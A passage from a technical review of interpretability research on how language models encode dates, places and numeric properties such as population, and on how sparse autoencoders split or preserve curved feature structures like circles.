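H contains the centred values of the pieces for each work, and X contains the centred activations. Multiplying target values by A gives the ridge probe's predictions for them, so multiplying by I − A gives its errors. S measures how much a function bends, and Σ measures its variance. The eigenvalue ν is therefore a function's penalty for probe error and bending, relative to its variance. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give the smooth functions that the activations encode best.

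A second regression finds the direction uₖ in which the activations change with each function fₖ. Together, these give an estimate of the manifold itself:

φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 US places from Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, with half of each list for training and half for testing. For the works, the best-predicted function was almost exactly the release year in every layer. For the places, three functions were much easier to predict than the rest, and the best of them scored higher than either latitude or longitude, so the model's main geographic axes are not quite latitude and longitude.

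### Decades and states after rotation

Rotating a set of these functions gives another set that describes the same manifold. Modell took the best five functions for time and the best 32 for places at layer 16 and applied Varimax, a rotation that makes each function as close to zero as possible over most of its range. The rotated time functions separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of the place functions peaked over a single US state.

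The rotated time functions had R² values of 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34 on the test data. Rotation leaves their average roughly unchanged, so if the original first function scored about 0.79, as Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for the year did, the other four must have averaged only about 0.3. The model therefore encodes a work's broad position in time much better than any finer detail.

The model may not store a list of decades and states, because a smooth curve could give a similar result. A straight line can cut off any run of neighbouring hours on a clock face, so being able to separate a decade from the others doesn't mean the model stores it separately. Slow waves can also add up to a bump. With five functions for 70 years, Varimax will tend to produce bumps about 14 years wide, whatever the model's own categories are. Similarly, 32 functions for the mainland United States will tend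 to produce patches about the size of a state.

The evidence for a list would be stronger if the patches followed state borders, because smooth waves would not be expected to stop there. Modell reports that many of the patches match states but doesn't measure how sharply they change at the border. For time, one could plot the average prediction for well-known works against their release year. A list of decades would give similar predictions for 1971 and 1979 and a jump at 1980, while a smooth timeline would give a steady rise.

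### Steering the release year

Modell also tested whether the time manifold affects the model's answers. At the last token of a title, the intervention adds a multiple of the manifold's position for a target year z:

x ← x + αφ̂(z), with α = 100

The test covered every layer and every target year from 1950 onward, using 1,400 works, 200 from each decade. It measured the probability that the model would complete a sentence about a work's release date with a year within two years of the target.

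The intervention often moved the answer towards the target. It worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and became much less effective after layer 15. It had no effect from layer 20 onwards, presumably because the model had already passed the date on to later tokens. Except when the target was in the 1950s, the model still nearly always answered with a year. This makes it unlikely that the intervention simply disrupted the model, and it shows that later layers use the directions of the manifold.

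This result is weaker evidence for a continuous timeline. If the intervention only conveyed the right decade and the model then picked a year at random, it would land within two years of the target 44% of the time on average. The change was also unnaturally large. The position φ̂(z) is on the scale of the average difference that the release year makes to an activation, and the intervention used a hundred times that. The decimal circles in calendar arithmetic similarly needed ten times their natural radius. These directions clearly affect the model's answer, but a normal-sized change along them may not be enough to override all the other information the model has about a song.

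### Regions at several scales

Gurnee and Tegmark suggest a structure between a map and a list, which they call a hierarchical mesh. The model would have reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and cities, and would represent each place as a weighted sum of the nearest ones. St Louis, on Missouri's border with Illinois, might combine a strong Missouri component with a weaker one for Illinois and a general one for the Midwest. The mesh works like a smooth map if neighbouring components overlap, because positions between them then have a meaning, but it is a list with several levels if each place activates only its own state's component.

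*Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) used sparse autoencoders and found that features for place names show spatial patterns. This gives some support to the idea of regional components, but the patterns alone don't show whether neighbouring components overlap, so they are consistent with both versions of the mesh.

There is still little evidence from newer models. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) recovered chronological and geographic orderings from commercial text-embedding models by projecting texts onto the difference between examples from opposite ends of a range. Both a smooth map and a list of related regions would produce such orderings. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) clustered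 hidden states for points across London and Los Angeles without using their coordinates. The clusters formed only coarse patterns, too incoherent to be useful for reasoning about locations within the cities. This fits the low scores for New York in Llama 2, although current models may represent cities in more detail than either result suggests.

The evidence favours the view that language models represent places as related regions at several scales, rather than as a detailed map or a plain list of countries. Llama 2 7B represents a place's country most accurately, with some spatial order within the country, and probes of the model can locate countries they were not trained on. It is unclear how borders affect the representation, because no experiment here has compared nearby places on opposite sides of a border with places equally far apart on the same side.

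For dates, the order is clearer and leaving out a period does less damage, so a continuous timeline is more plausible, though it is imprecise. If the works were spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, an R² of 0.79 for the 7B model would mean a typical error of about nine years, and 0.89 for the 70B model would mean about seven. With errors that large, it would be hard to distinguish a model that places works smoothly along a timeline from one that represents only their decade, sometimes wrongly.

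## Population, elevation and other numeric properties of named things

Language models can state many numbers about named things besides locations and release dates, such as Karl Popper's birth year or a small town's population. A model might store each number as a separate fact, or it might arrange all towns on one scale of size, so that a town's position gives at least a rough population. If there is a scale, the activations for a thousand towns should predict the population the model will state for another town, but if the facts are separate, those activations won't help predict it.

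### Predicting the model's answer

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for such scales in Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B. For each of six properties, they took 1,000 well-known entities from Wikidata and asked questions such as "What is the population of Akhisar?". They recorded the activation at the last token of the entity's name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They used this activation to predict the number the model would output, whether or not that number was correct.

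Their method was partial least squares (PLS), which, unlike PCA, finds directions in which the activations vary together with a chosen quantity. Let X hold the centred activations, one row per entity, and let y hold the centred values of the quantity. The first PLS direction is the unit vector w for which Xw has the largest covariance with y. This vector is proportional to Xᵀy, so each coordinate's weight is proportional to that coordinate's covariance with the quantity. PLS then subtracts what the first component explains, repeats the step on the remainder, and combines the components in a regression to predict y.

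The table shows the best R² in each model, and how many components Llama 2 13B needed to reach 95% of its best score.

| Property | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 4 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 6 |
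| Population | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 2 |

Predictions failed when the researchers shuffled the numbers among the entities, so a list of unrelated facts can't explain the results, at least for the first five properties.

Heinzerling and Inui conclude from the small number of PLS components that the models encode most of this information in two to six dimensions. But the number of components doesn't show how many dimensions a curve of populations would span. However many components PLS uses, its prediction is a single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Extra components improve the weights, partly by cancelling out unrelated information about the entity.

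The target was the models' own answers, so wrong answers alone don't explain the low score for elevation. The researchers chose the layer using birth years alone, and the models may determine elevation in a later one. The questions may also have lowered the score. The published examples are towns, regions and an island rather than mountains, and "How high is Cottbus?" is an odd question about a city.

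### Raising and lowering the number

To test whether these directions affect the answer, Heinzerling and Inui moved the activations of 100 new entities along one PLS direction at a time. They did this in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name, varying the size of the change across the range they had found with PLS in the training data. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the size of the change and the number in the model's answer. The correlation is 1 if every step raises the number, even by uneven amounts, and slightly lower if the number sometimes stays the same.

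Without intervention, Llama 2 13B's answer for Popper's birth year was correct, at 1902. Intervening along the fifth direction for birth years produced answers from 1880 to 2012, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The first direction worked less well, because the answer was 1815 at one end and 1941 at the other but dropped to 1619 in between.

The average correlation in this model was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation and 0.90 for the year someone's career began. It was lower for population (0.65) and longitude (0.55). Longitude is a special case because its values wrap round at 180°.

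Although elevation was the hardest property to predict, it was among the easiest to change, possibly because the intervention doesn't need a precise scale of elevations. Any direction that makes the model output larger numbers would produce a high rank correlation.

### In order but not to scale

Heinzerling and Inui call a representation monotonic if moving along one direction always increases the value. Their definition takes three entities with values q_h > q_i > q_j and activations x_h, x_i and x_j, and requires

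x_h − x_j = α_hj·u  and  x_i − x_j = α_ij·u,  with α_hj > α_ij > 0

Here u is the direction for the property. No real activations meet this definition exactly, because two towns differ in much more than their population. The interventions instead test whether artificial steps along u change the answer in the right order.

The definition says nothing about how large the steps are. In a metric code, they would also have to match the differences between the values:

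α_ij = c·(q_i − q_j)  or  α_ij = c·(log q_i − log q_j)

where c is a constant. The logarithmic version would suit populations, which range from hundreds to millions, and would resemble the spacing of written numbers.

Five invented cities show how much a monotonic code can get wrong.

| City | True population | Predicted population |
|---|---|---|
| Arvel | 40,000 | 600,000 |
| Brenmoor | 90,000 | 620,000 |
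| Castrine | 250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Dunholt | 800,000 | 2,550,000 |
| Eskary | 3,000,000 | 2,600,000 |

The predictions put all five cities in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1. But R² is −0.43, which means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. They place Brenmoor and Castrine 1,880,000 people apart when the true difference is 160,000, and Dunholt and Eskary 50,000 apart when the true difference is 2,200,000. The predictions also fall into two clumps with a wide gap between them, as they might if the model had only learned to separate small cities from large ones.

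The code in this example is monotonic but not smooth, because a small step in population can produce a large jump in the code. A monotonic code can also be noisy, with the right order only on average. It can be straight or curved, because the value can rise steadily in one direction while the activations bend in others.

Heinzerling and Inui modified Llama 2 13B in steps to change its answer for the population of Zittau, a town in eastern Germany, and the answer changed unevenly. The unmodified model's answer was 40,000. Steps in one direction lowered it to 25,000 and eventually 12,000. In the other direction, a single step raised it to 10 million, and further steps gave 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. The rank correlation was 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the plateaus reflect how tokenisers split numbers and which figures are common in text, such as the populations of China and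 the world.

### One scale for every property

The jump from a town to the population of the world suggests that the direction partly represents "a larger number" rather than "a larger town". If so, moving along it should also change answers about other properties. Heinzerling and Inui tested this by changing activations along the direction for one property and asking about another. In Llama 2 7B, the average rank correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. In the 13B model, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.58.

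They suggest that the smaller model mostly uses a general scale from small to large and converts it into years, metres or people depending on the question. The larger model might also use a separate scale for each property. However, the difference between the models is uncertain, because the 13B model's average of 0.85, with a spread of only 0.07, is hard to reconcile with its scores of 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

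Some side effects are also reasonable. Moving a person's birth year changed the stated death year with a correlation of 0.68, and someone born a century later should die later. A clearer test would use only pairs of properties that are unrelated in the real world. The researchers also leave open whether a shift of 100 years in a birth date corresponds to 100 metres of elevation or to a change that is similarly large relative to the range of elevations.

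Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, tested whether Llama 3 8B represents "high" and "low" the same way for different properties of regions and companies. Their data included 3,142 US counties. They rescaled every property to the same mean and variance, trained a small neural network to predict all but one of them from the activations, and then applied it to the one they had left out. If the representation were shared, the network should have ranked the regions or companies well on the omitted property. But its rankings were usually less accurate than those from the model's own written answers, and a linear probe gave similar results.

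This is evidence against a single precise scale, but the model could still represent large and small in a general way, because a probe can transfer partly and still do worse than the written answers. Probes also transferred poorly between countries for the same property, such as when the researchers trained them on unemployment in Britain and the EU and tested them on the US. The failures may therefore come as much from the probes as from differences between properties.

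Chemical elements provide some evidence that different properties have overlapping directions. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, trained a separate linear probe for each of several properties of the elements in Llama-3.1-70B. The probes' directions were more similar than chance in the middle layers and separated again towards the output. But many of these properties are closely related. An element's atomic number (its number of protons) largely determines its row in the periodic table, so probes for the two would overlap even if the model had no general scale.

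### Who was born first

A scale would be most useful for comparisons. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on which of two people was born or died first, and which of two places was further north. The test used only people and places for which the model had given the correct value when asked directly. With the best prompts, it still answered only about 75% of the questions about people and 56% of those about latitude correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

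Five PLS components predicted each property with an R² above 0.8. The researchers then moved the activation at the second name along the first PLS direction and counted how often the answer switched between yes and no. For birth and death years, the answer switched much more often than with random directions. For latitude the difference was smaller, perhaps because the model's answers were already close to chance. The effect disappeared about halfway through the layers. Birth years gave similar results in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, although Qwen often failed to answer the comparison questions properly even without intervention.

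These results show that the direction influences comparisons, but not that the model compares two positions on a scale. El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer, whichever way it changed. If the question is whether Einstein was born before Newton, moving Newton to a later year should turn "no" into "yes" but never the reverse. Counting the two kinds of change separately would be a stronger test.

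Models also often fail to use numbers they can recall when comparing two entities. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten properties, including the elevation of mountains, the length of rivers and the population of cities. Ranking two entities by the numbers a model gave for each separately was consistently more accurate than asking the model to compare them.

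Three shortcuts influenced the comparisons. To separate them, the researchers balanced the questions so that each pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the others. The order of the names had the largest effect in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model favoured. Models were also 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger entity was more famous. The largest models were about 1.5 times as likely to be right when their own numerical estimates were in the correct order, while most of the smaller ones depended more on the order of the names. Asking the models to reason in writing made them use their estimates more consistently.

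### Less famous names

Fame is also a problem for the probes, because large things tend to be famous. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted how often 215 countries and territories appear in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of open models. Mentions and area had a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so mentions account for about 38% of the variation in log area. A probe for population could get part of its score from how well known a place is. Testing the probe on equally famous towns would control for this, but shuffling the numbers doesn't.

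When comparing countries, small models that Chan and colleagues trained at first favoured the country with more mentions, then the one in a particular position in the question, and only later the correct one. Even late in training, the models were more accurate when the correct country also had more mentions.

Rare entities probably fit the scales less well, but the evidence is limited. Heinzerling and Inui used only the most prominent tenth of entities, and El-Shangiti and colleagues removed those whose values the model couldn't give correctly. In Barenholtz's word-embedding comparison, some places and historical figures had no vector of their own, presumably because they were less prominent. R² was 0.13 to 0.28 lower for these names, in both language models and word embeddings. For the historical figures, part of this drop arises because their death years were less spread out. With the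 same typical error, the narrower range alone would reduce an R² of 0.82 to about 0.73.

The county data suggest that a model can store both individual facts and a rough scale. Llama 3 8B stated the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, but its answers for other properties, such as unemployment, clustered on a few values. Linear probes gave estimates that were more evenly spread but rarely exact. For the less common statistics, the probes ranked counties more accurately than the written answers did, but for population the written answers were at least as good. Buckmann and colleagues also trained a probe on the populations of US states and applied it to counties. It did worse than random in the Llama models, although the same approach worked in Microsoft's Phi models. The probe had only 51 training examples, and it had to extrapolate because most counties have fewer people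 than any state. Its failure therefore doesn't show whether the Llama models lack a common scale for states and counties or have a curved one.

### A spiral of elements

The only evidence of curvature for these properties concerns atomic number. Lei and Cooper assumed a shape for the first 50 elements and fitted a linear map between that shape and the activations in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B. They used an element's position in the shape, without its real activation, to calculate a new activation. They inserted this into the model and checked which atomic number the model output. When the shape was a spiral, the angle depended on the element's group (its column in the periodic table).

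| Assumed shape | Dimensions | Within 2 of the true number | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 38% | 0.89 |
| Grid of number, group and row | 3 | 48% | 0.81 |
| Spiral | 3 | 70% | 0.76 |
| Widening spiral | 3 | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | 3 | 20% | 0.64 |

The grid is the fairest comparison for the spirals because it has the same number of dimensions. The spirals more often gave a number close to the right one, but the straight line had the highest R², so its large errors must have been less serious. The spirals' advantage is smaller than it looks, because a widening spiral fitted to prompts about plain numbers, with no mention of elements, still reached 48%. If the spiral is real, its bends probably reflect chemistry more than the size of the number. For example, sodium and potassium have atomic numbers 11 and 19 but are at the same angle because they belong to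 the same group.

None of these studies reports a curve for population or elevation. PLS would not reveal one by itself because, like a linear probe, it can predict the value whether the representation is straight or curved. The studies also didn't test for narrow units, such as a neuron or SAE feature that responds only to towns with 50,000 to 100,000 inhabitants.

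## How sparse features divide a curve among themselves

An SAE might have a feature that responds only to towns with 50,000 to 100,000 inhabitants, even if the language model represents population on one smooth scale. The SAE has to rebuild each activation from a few directions, and it can do this for a curve by giving each stretch its own direction. So if a feature responds only to the 1970s, the model may have a separate state for that decade, or the SAE may have cut a smooth curve into pieces.

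### Three ways to rebuild a circle

Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle with a radius of one. An SAE can only use its directions with positive weights. Three directions at 120° to each other are then enough to rebuild every point exactly, because each point lies between two of them. If a point is at an angle θ from one direction and 120° − θ from the next, the weights are

a = sin(120° − θ) / sin 120°  and  b = sin θ / sin 120°

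Halfway between the two directions, both weights are 1. The same three directions serve the whole circle, so this is compact capture.

Now suppose that only one feature can be active at a time, and that the SAE has n evenly spaced directions. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the best weight is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. Since φ takes every value between −π/n and π/n equally often, the average error as a share of the squared length is

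(n/2π) ∫ sin² φ dφ = ½(1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n))

Seven directions leave an error of 6.4%, and fourteen leave 1.7%. For a large number of directions n, the error is close to π²/(3n²), so doubling n cuts it to about a quarter. With seven directions, each feature responds only to a 51° arc, so its tuning curve is a narrow bump. This division of a continuous circle into separate arcs is called shattering.

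In dilution, several features respond to each point, and their arcs overlap. For example, each point might activate the nearest four of the fourteen directions, although two would be enough to represent it. Neighbouring points then share most of their active features, but no small group of features covers the whole circle.

| Arrangement | Features for the circle | Active at each point | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
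| Compact capture | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Shattering | 7 | 1 | 6.4% |
| Shattering | 14 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Dilution | 14 | 4 | 0 |

A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show which arrangement an SAE has learned.

### What compact capture requires

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE captures a shape compactly if three conditions hold. Its dictionary must contain k directions that exactly span the shape's k-dimensional subspace. The absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is about 0.33 for a circle and 0.09 for a curve in six dimensions, like the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The SAE must also reconstruct the shape with a small error.

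The limit on overlap rules out most forms of tiling, because features for neighbouring stretches point in similar directions. With seven directions evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Even the three directions at 120° break the limit, with a cosine similarity of −0.5. The theorem therefore describes what happens once a suitable dictionary exists, but does not show whether training will produce one. It also assumes an idealised procedure that searches for the best directions for each activation, whereas a real SAE computes all its feature activations in a single step.

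Bhalla and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark to see what training actually produces. It contained 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points on four of these shapes in a 128-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with 512 features and allowed between 3 and 25 of them to be active at a time. For each shape, they picked the few features whose directions explained it best and measured how well those features alone could rebuild it.

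The SAEs went through all three arrangements as the number of active features rose. With very few, they shattered the shapes and used the same features for unrelated ones. With somewhat more, a compact group of features represented each shape, and with many, the shapes became diluted. The best setting is less clear. Scores peaked at about four active features, or one per shape, although the shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, while the method for regrouping features, described below, worked best with 8 to 16 active features.

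The benchmark is also easier than a language model because its shapes have about 126 embedding dimensions in total and 128 are available, so they hardly need to share dimensions.

### Five types of SAE on one model

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared five types, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features:

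- The standard type penalises the sum of the activations.
- JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold that it must exceed.
- TopK keeps only the k largest activations for each token.
- BatchTopK keeps k per token on average, so some tokens can have more than others.
- Matryoshka SAEs contain nested groups of features, each of which has to rebuild the activation on its own.

The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the researchers analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each quantity, they picked features one at a time, each time adding the one that explained the most remaining variance. The total variance explained levelled off only when the number of selected features was much larger than the embedding dimension of the shape. The researchers conclude that current SAEs dilute these shapes.

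The published result averages over all quantities and SAE types, so it can't show whether, say, years are more fragmented than temperatures. Some of the extra features may be necessary, because the later components of a curve can carry information about distances. The weekday prompts also mentioned a time of day, which Llama represents largely outside the plane of the weekday ring, so some of the features for these prompts may encode the time.

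For weekdays, the researchers sampled points from the space of the first three principal components and coloured each one by its most active feature. The colours divided the space into regions that matched the days. The borders mostly followed angles in TopK SAEs and were straight lines in standard SAEs. The method would produce separate regions even if each feature responded to several days, because every point has only one most active feature. The match between regions and days is more informative, but we would also expect it if the activations already lie in seven clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found in the same model.

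### Decades, final digits and the tokeniser

Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves over years for the ten leading features in each SAE. Most of the SAEs had features that each responded to years ending in a particular digit, so their activation rose and fell every ten years. Other features each responded to a particular decade. A year such as 1984 would then activate both a feature for the 1980s and one for years ending in 4.

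Both patterns could come from the tokeniser. The prompts had the form "The date is 1984", and the researchers took the activation at the last token. For 1984 that token is the "4" after "198", and any feature that responds to "4" will activate every ten years, however the model represents time.

The decade feature has an equally simple explanation. Among four-digit years, only those of the 1980s begin with the token "198". If attention copies this token's identity to the final position, a feature that responds to it will look exactly like one for the 1980s. The feature may therefore reflect how the tokeniser splits years rather than how the model represents time.

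Llama 3 8B also encodes the digits of single-token numbers, so a feature for the final digit could exist even when a number isn't split between tokens. Ages would be a good test because Llama 3 uses one token for each number below 1,000 (*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports this for 99 and 100). Bhalla and colleagues already have activations for 99 ages, from sentences such as "They are 34 years old.", where the last token comes after the number. If features for these ages also repeated every ten years, the split between tokens couldn't be the cause. But they plotted tuning curves only for years, hue and sentence length.

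### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE spreads a curve over many features, researchers need to identify which features belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features by cosine similarity and found the weekday and month circles in two models. This method can miss members of a group because their directions may not be similar. When seven features tile a circle, those on nearly opposite sides have a cosine similarity of −0.90, and in a compact group the directions may be at right angles.

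Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active on the same tokens. Simply counting how often two features coincide isn't enough, because a feature that is nearly always active coincides with everything. The researchers used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

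p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum covers every pair of features. The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together once the others are held fixed, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent.

In compact capture, the features of a shape are active together, so the couplings between them should be mostly positive. In shattering, only one feature of the group is active at a time, so the couplings should be mostly negative. Dilution should produce a mixture. The researchers therefore grouped features that had strong couplings of either sign, then used PCA to check whether each group's activations had a low-dimensional structure.

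Bhalla and colleagues compared this approach with others by taking the three leading features for each of colours, weekdays and temperature and trying to sort the nine features into the right groups. The groups were separated most clearly by Ising couplings and by conditional co-activation, which is how often one feature is active when another is. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths both failed. The test is small, and it doesn't show that the Ising model improves on conditional co-activation, which is much simpler.

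When the researchers applied the full method to a BatchTopK SAE without specifying which quantities to look for, they recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. They also found an unexpected group that encoded how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement was.

Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call such regrouping an unreliable workaround. Features that respond to several unrelated things obscure the couplings, and the method works least well on diluted shapes, which is how they classify those in current SAEs. It is also hard to tell a shattered group from a collection of unrelated rare features. If two features are each active on one token in 100,000, they would be active together by chance only once in ten billion tokens, so never seeing them together in a smaller sample is almost no evidence that they exclude each other.

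### When finer tiling crowds out other concepts

A large SAE could keep dividing a common curve into smaller stretches instead of learning rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would be worthwhile. They first trained small SAEs on points from a circle, with no language model involved. The SAEs tiled the circle, and those with more features had a slightly lower loss.

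The sparsity penalty explains this. Even if two neighbouring directions rebuild every point exactly, their weights have to add up to more than one except when the point lies on one of the directions. With n directions, the average sum of the weights is

(n/π) tan(π/n)

The penalty is 1.65 for three directions, 1.27 for four, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Adding directions therefore reduces it even when they can't improve the reconstruction.

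In a full SAE, this gain has to compete with the gain from learning something new. Michaud and colleagues write the total loss as

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is how often concept i occurs, nᵢ is how many features the SAE uses for it, and Lᵢ is the remaining loss whenever the concept occurs. The nᵢ must add up to the size of the dictionary, N. If every concept is a single direction, the SAE should simply give one feature to each of the N most common concepts.

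For curved concepts, the researchers assume that the loss falls as n^(−β), and that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). A small β means that finer tiling keeps helping for a long time, while a large α means that new concepts quickly become too rare to matter much. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts the SAE learns grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

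N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would cover only about five times as many concepts. A single very common curve can cause this shortfall. In one simulation where only the most common concept was curved, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts.

The quantities in this literature are less likely to cause such extreme waste than the general argument suggests. With 24 directions on a plain circle, the average sum of the weights is already within 1% of its minimum, so thousands more directions would reduce it very little. Higher-dimensional shapes leave much more room for tiling. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features.

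The tiling stopped when the strength of a concept varied as well as its value. When the researchers trained SAEs on points whose distance from the centre ranged from 0.5 to 2, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, one for each end of every axis, or four for a circle. They regard this result as the strongest argument against runaway tiling in practice, since real concepts also vary in strength. The weekday circle, for instance, becomes a cone when the activations vary in strength.

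A likely reason is that a fixed threshold can't keep a feature narrow at every distance from the centre. Suppose a feature is active when the activation extends at least 0.9 along its direction. At a distance of 1 from the centre, it responds to points within 26° of its direction. At a distance of 2 it responds to points within 63°, and at 0.5 it doesn't respond at all. The researchers tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which use such thresholds. A TopK SAE chooses features by rank, and doubling the length of an activation needn't change the ranking, so it could still tile a shape whose points lie at different distances from the centre.

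### Looking for fine tiling in real SAEs

Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real SAEs waste features in this way, because neither α nor β is known for a real model. They tried to estimate α from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They ranked the features in two SAEs by how often each was active, and the frequencies fell with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but in their formula the exponent is −(1+α), which would make α negative and rule out the wasteful case. They also warn that tiling changes how often features are active, so these frequencies are a poor guide to the underlying concepts.

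A more direct check is to look for many features that point in almost the same direction, as they must if they tile a curve finely. The Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had few such features. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one the researchers examined closely, each such neighbour was dead, meaning that it was never active in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the still-active features responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether the SAE had started to tile these and then dropped the duplicates to reduce its penalty.

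This makes very fine tiling unlikely in Gemma Scope, but the check would miss the coarser tiling that Bhalla and colleagues describe. Neighbouring directions on a plain circle reach a cosine similarity of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them, so the check would not detect seven features for the weekdays or twelve for the months.

SAEs trained on Inception-v1, an older image model, had many more pairs of nearly identical directions. These may be duplicates rather than tiles, because the penalty on the sum of the activations barely discourages an SAE from splitting one feature into two copies.

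### Does the narrowness belong to the model?

The circle experiment shows that the sparsity penalty can produce narrow features even when the data does not come from a language model. The points lay evenly around the circle, so the data contained no separate states for the features to match.

SAEs trained on the same language model also learn different features. When Bhalla and colleagues matched features between their SAEs as closely as possible, the features' directions and their activations on random text still matched poorly. The activations agreed strongly only on inputs from one quantity, such as the weekdays. The SAEs had therefore preserved similar relations between the values but divided the values among features differently. If the model had a fixed set of narrow units, we would expect different SAEs to find more of the same ones.

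Steering with a single feature that covers only part of the curve works poorly, because pushing an activation along one fixed direction moves it off the curve instead of along it. A feature's meaning can also be hard to describe without the rest of its group, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains several earlier disappointing results with SAEs.

In other cases, the narrowness may come from the model. Dictionaries of different sizes produced very similar bumps for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although all of them had been trained to be sparse. The evidence is stronger for weekdays, because the seven clusters and the barriers between them appear in the activations without an SAE. A feature for Tuesday could therefore reflect a real cluster, even if the SAE would also have split a continuous ring.

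Individual neurons would be better evidence of tiling than SAE features, because the neurons in a transformer's MLPs are part of the network itself and no later sparsity penalty shapes their tuning curves. The idea of tiling comes from neuroscience recordings of real cells, such as place cells in the hippocampus, each of which responds when an animal is in one part of its surroundings.

Most of the neurons in earlier studies respond to more than one narrow range of values. The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B respond at regular intervals across the whole range of totals, and the place and time neurons in Llama 2 track location or date over a wide range. However, the methods used to select these neurons were not designed to find narrowly tuned ones. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons that write to the answer of a sum, while Gurnee and Tegmark selected neurons that align with a linear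 probe. A probe direction follows latitude or date across its whole range, so selecting neurons that align with it favours broad tuning curves and could easily miss a neuron that responds only to the 1970s.

One could instead record every MLP neuron while the model reads a quantity with many values, and count how many neurons respond to a single narrow range of values. Varying the SAE's sparsity would also help. If the features become narrower when fewer can be active, their width is a product of the SAE. If their borders stay in the same places, such as at the turn of each decade, they are more likely to follow something in the activations. Tokenisation could still cause those borders, so the values should all be single tokens.

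### Dictionaries for curved structures

Several newer methods are designed to keep a curve whole. A simple approach is to use points along the curve as dictionary entries and rebuild each activation as a weighted average of nearby points. Bhalla and colleagues show that this fails when an activation combines several quantities. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a place, each point must represent one combination, such as Tuesday in Lisbon. Covering seven days and 1,000 places could take 7,000 points, and none of them would isolate the weekday. Directions avoid this because one group of directions can represent the day and another the place.

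Block-sparse featurizers, which *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced for image models, keep this advantage. They divide the dictionary into small blocks of directions and limit the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) writes the activation as

x = Σ z_g D_g + ε

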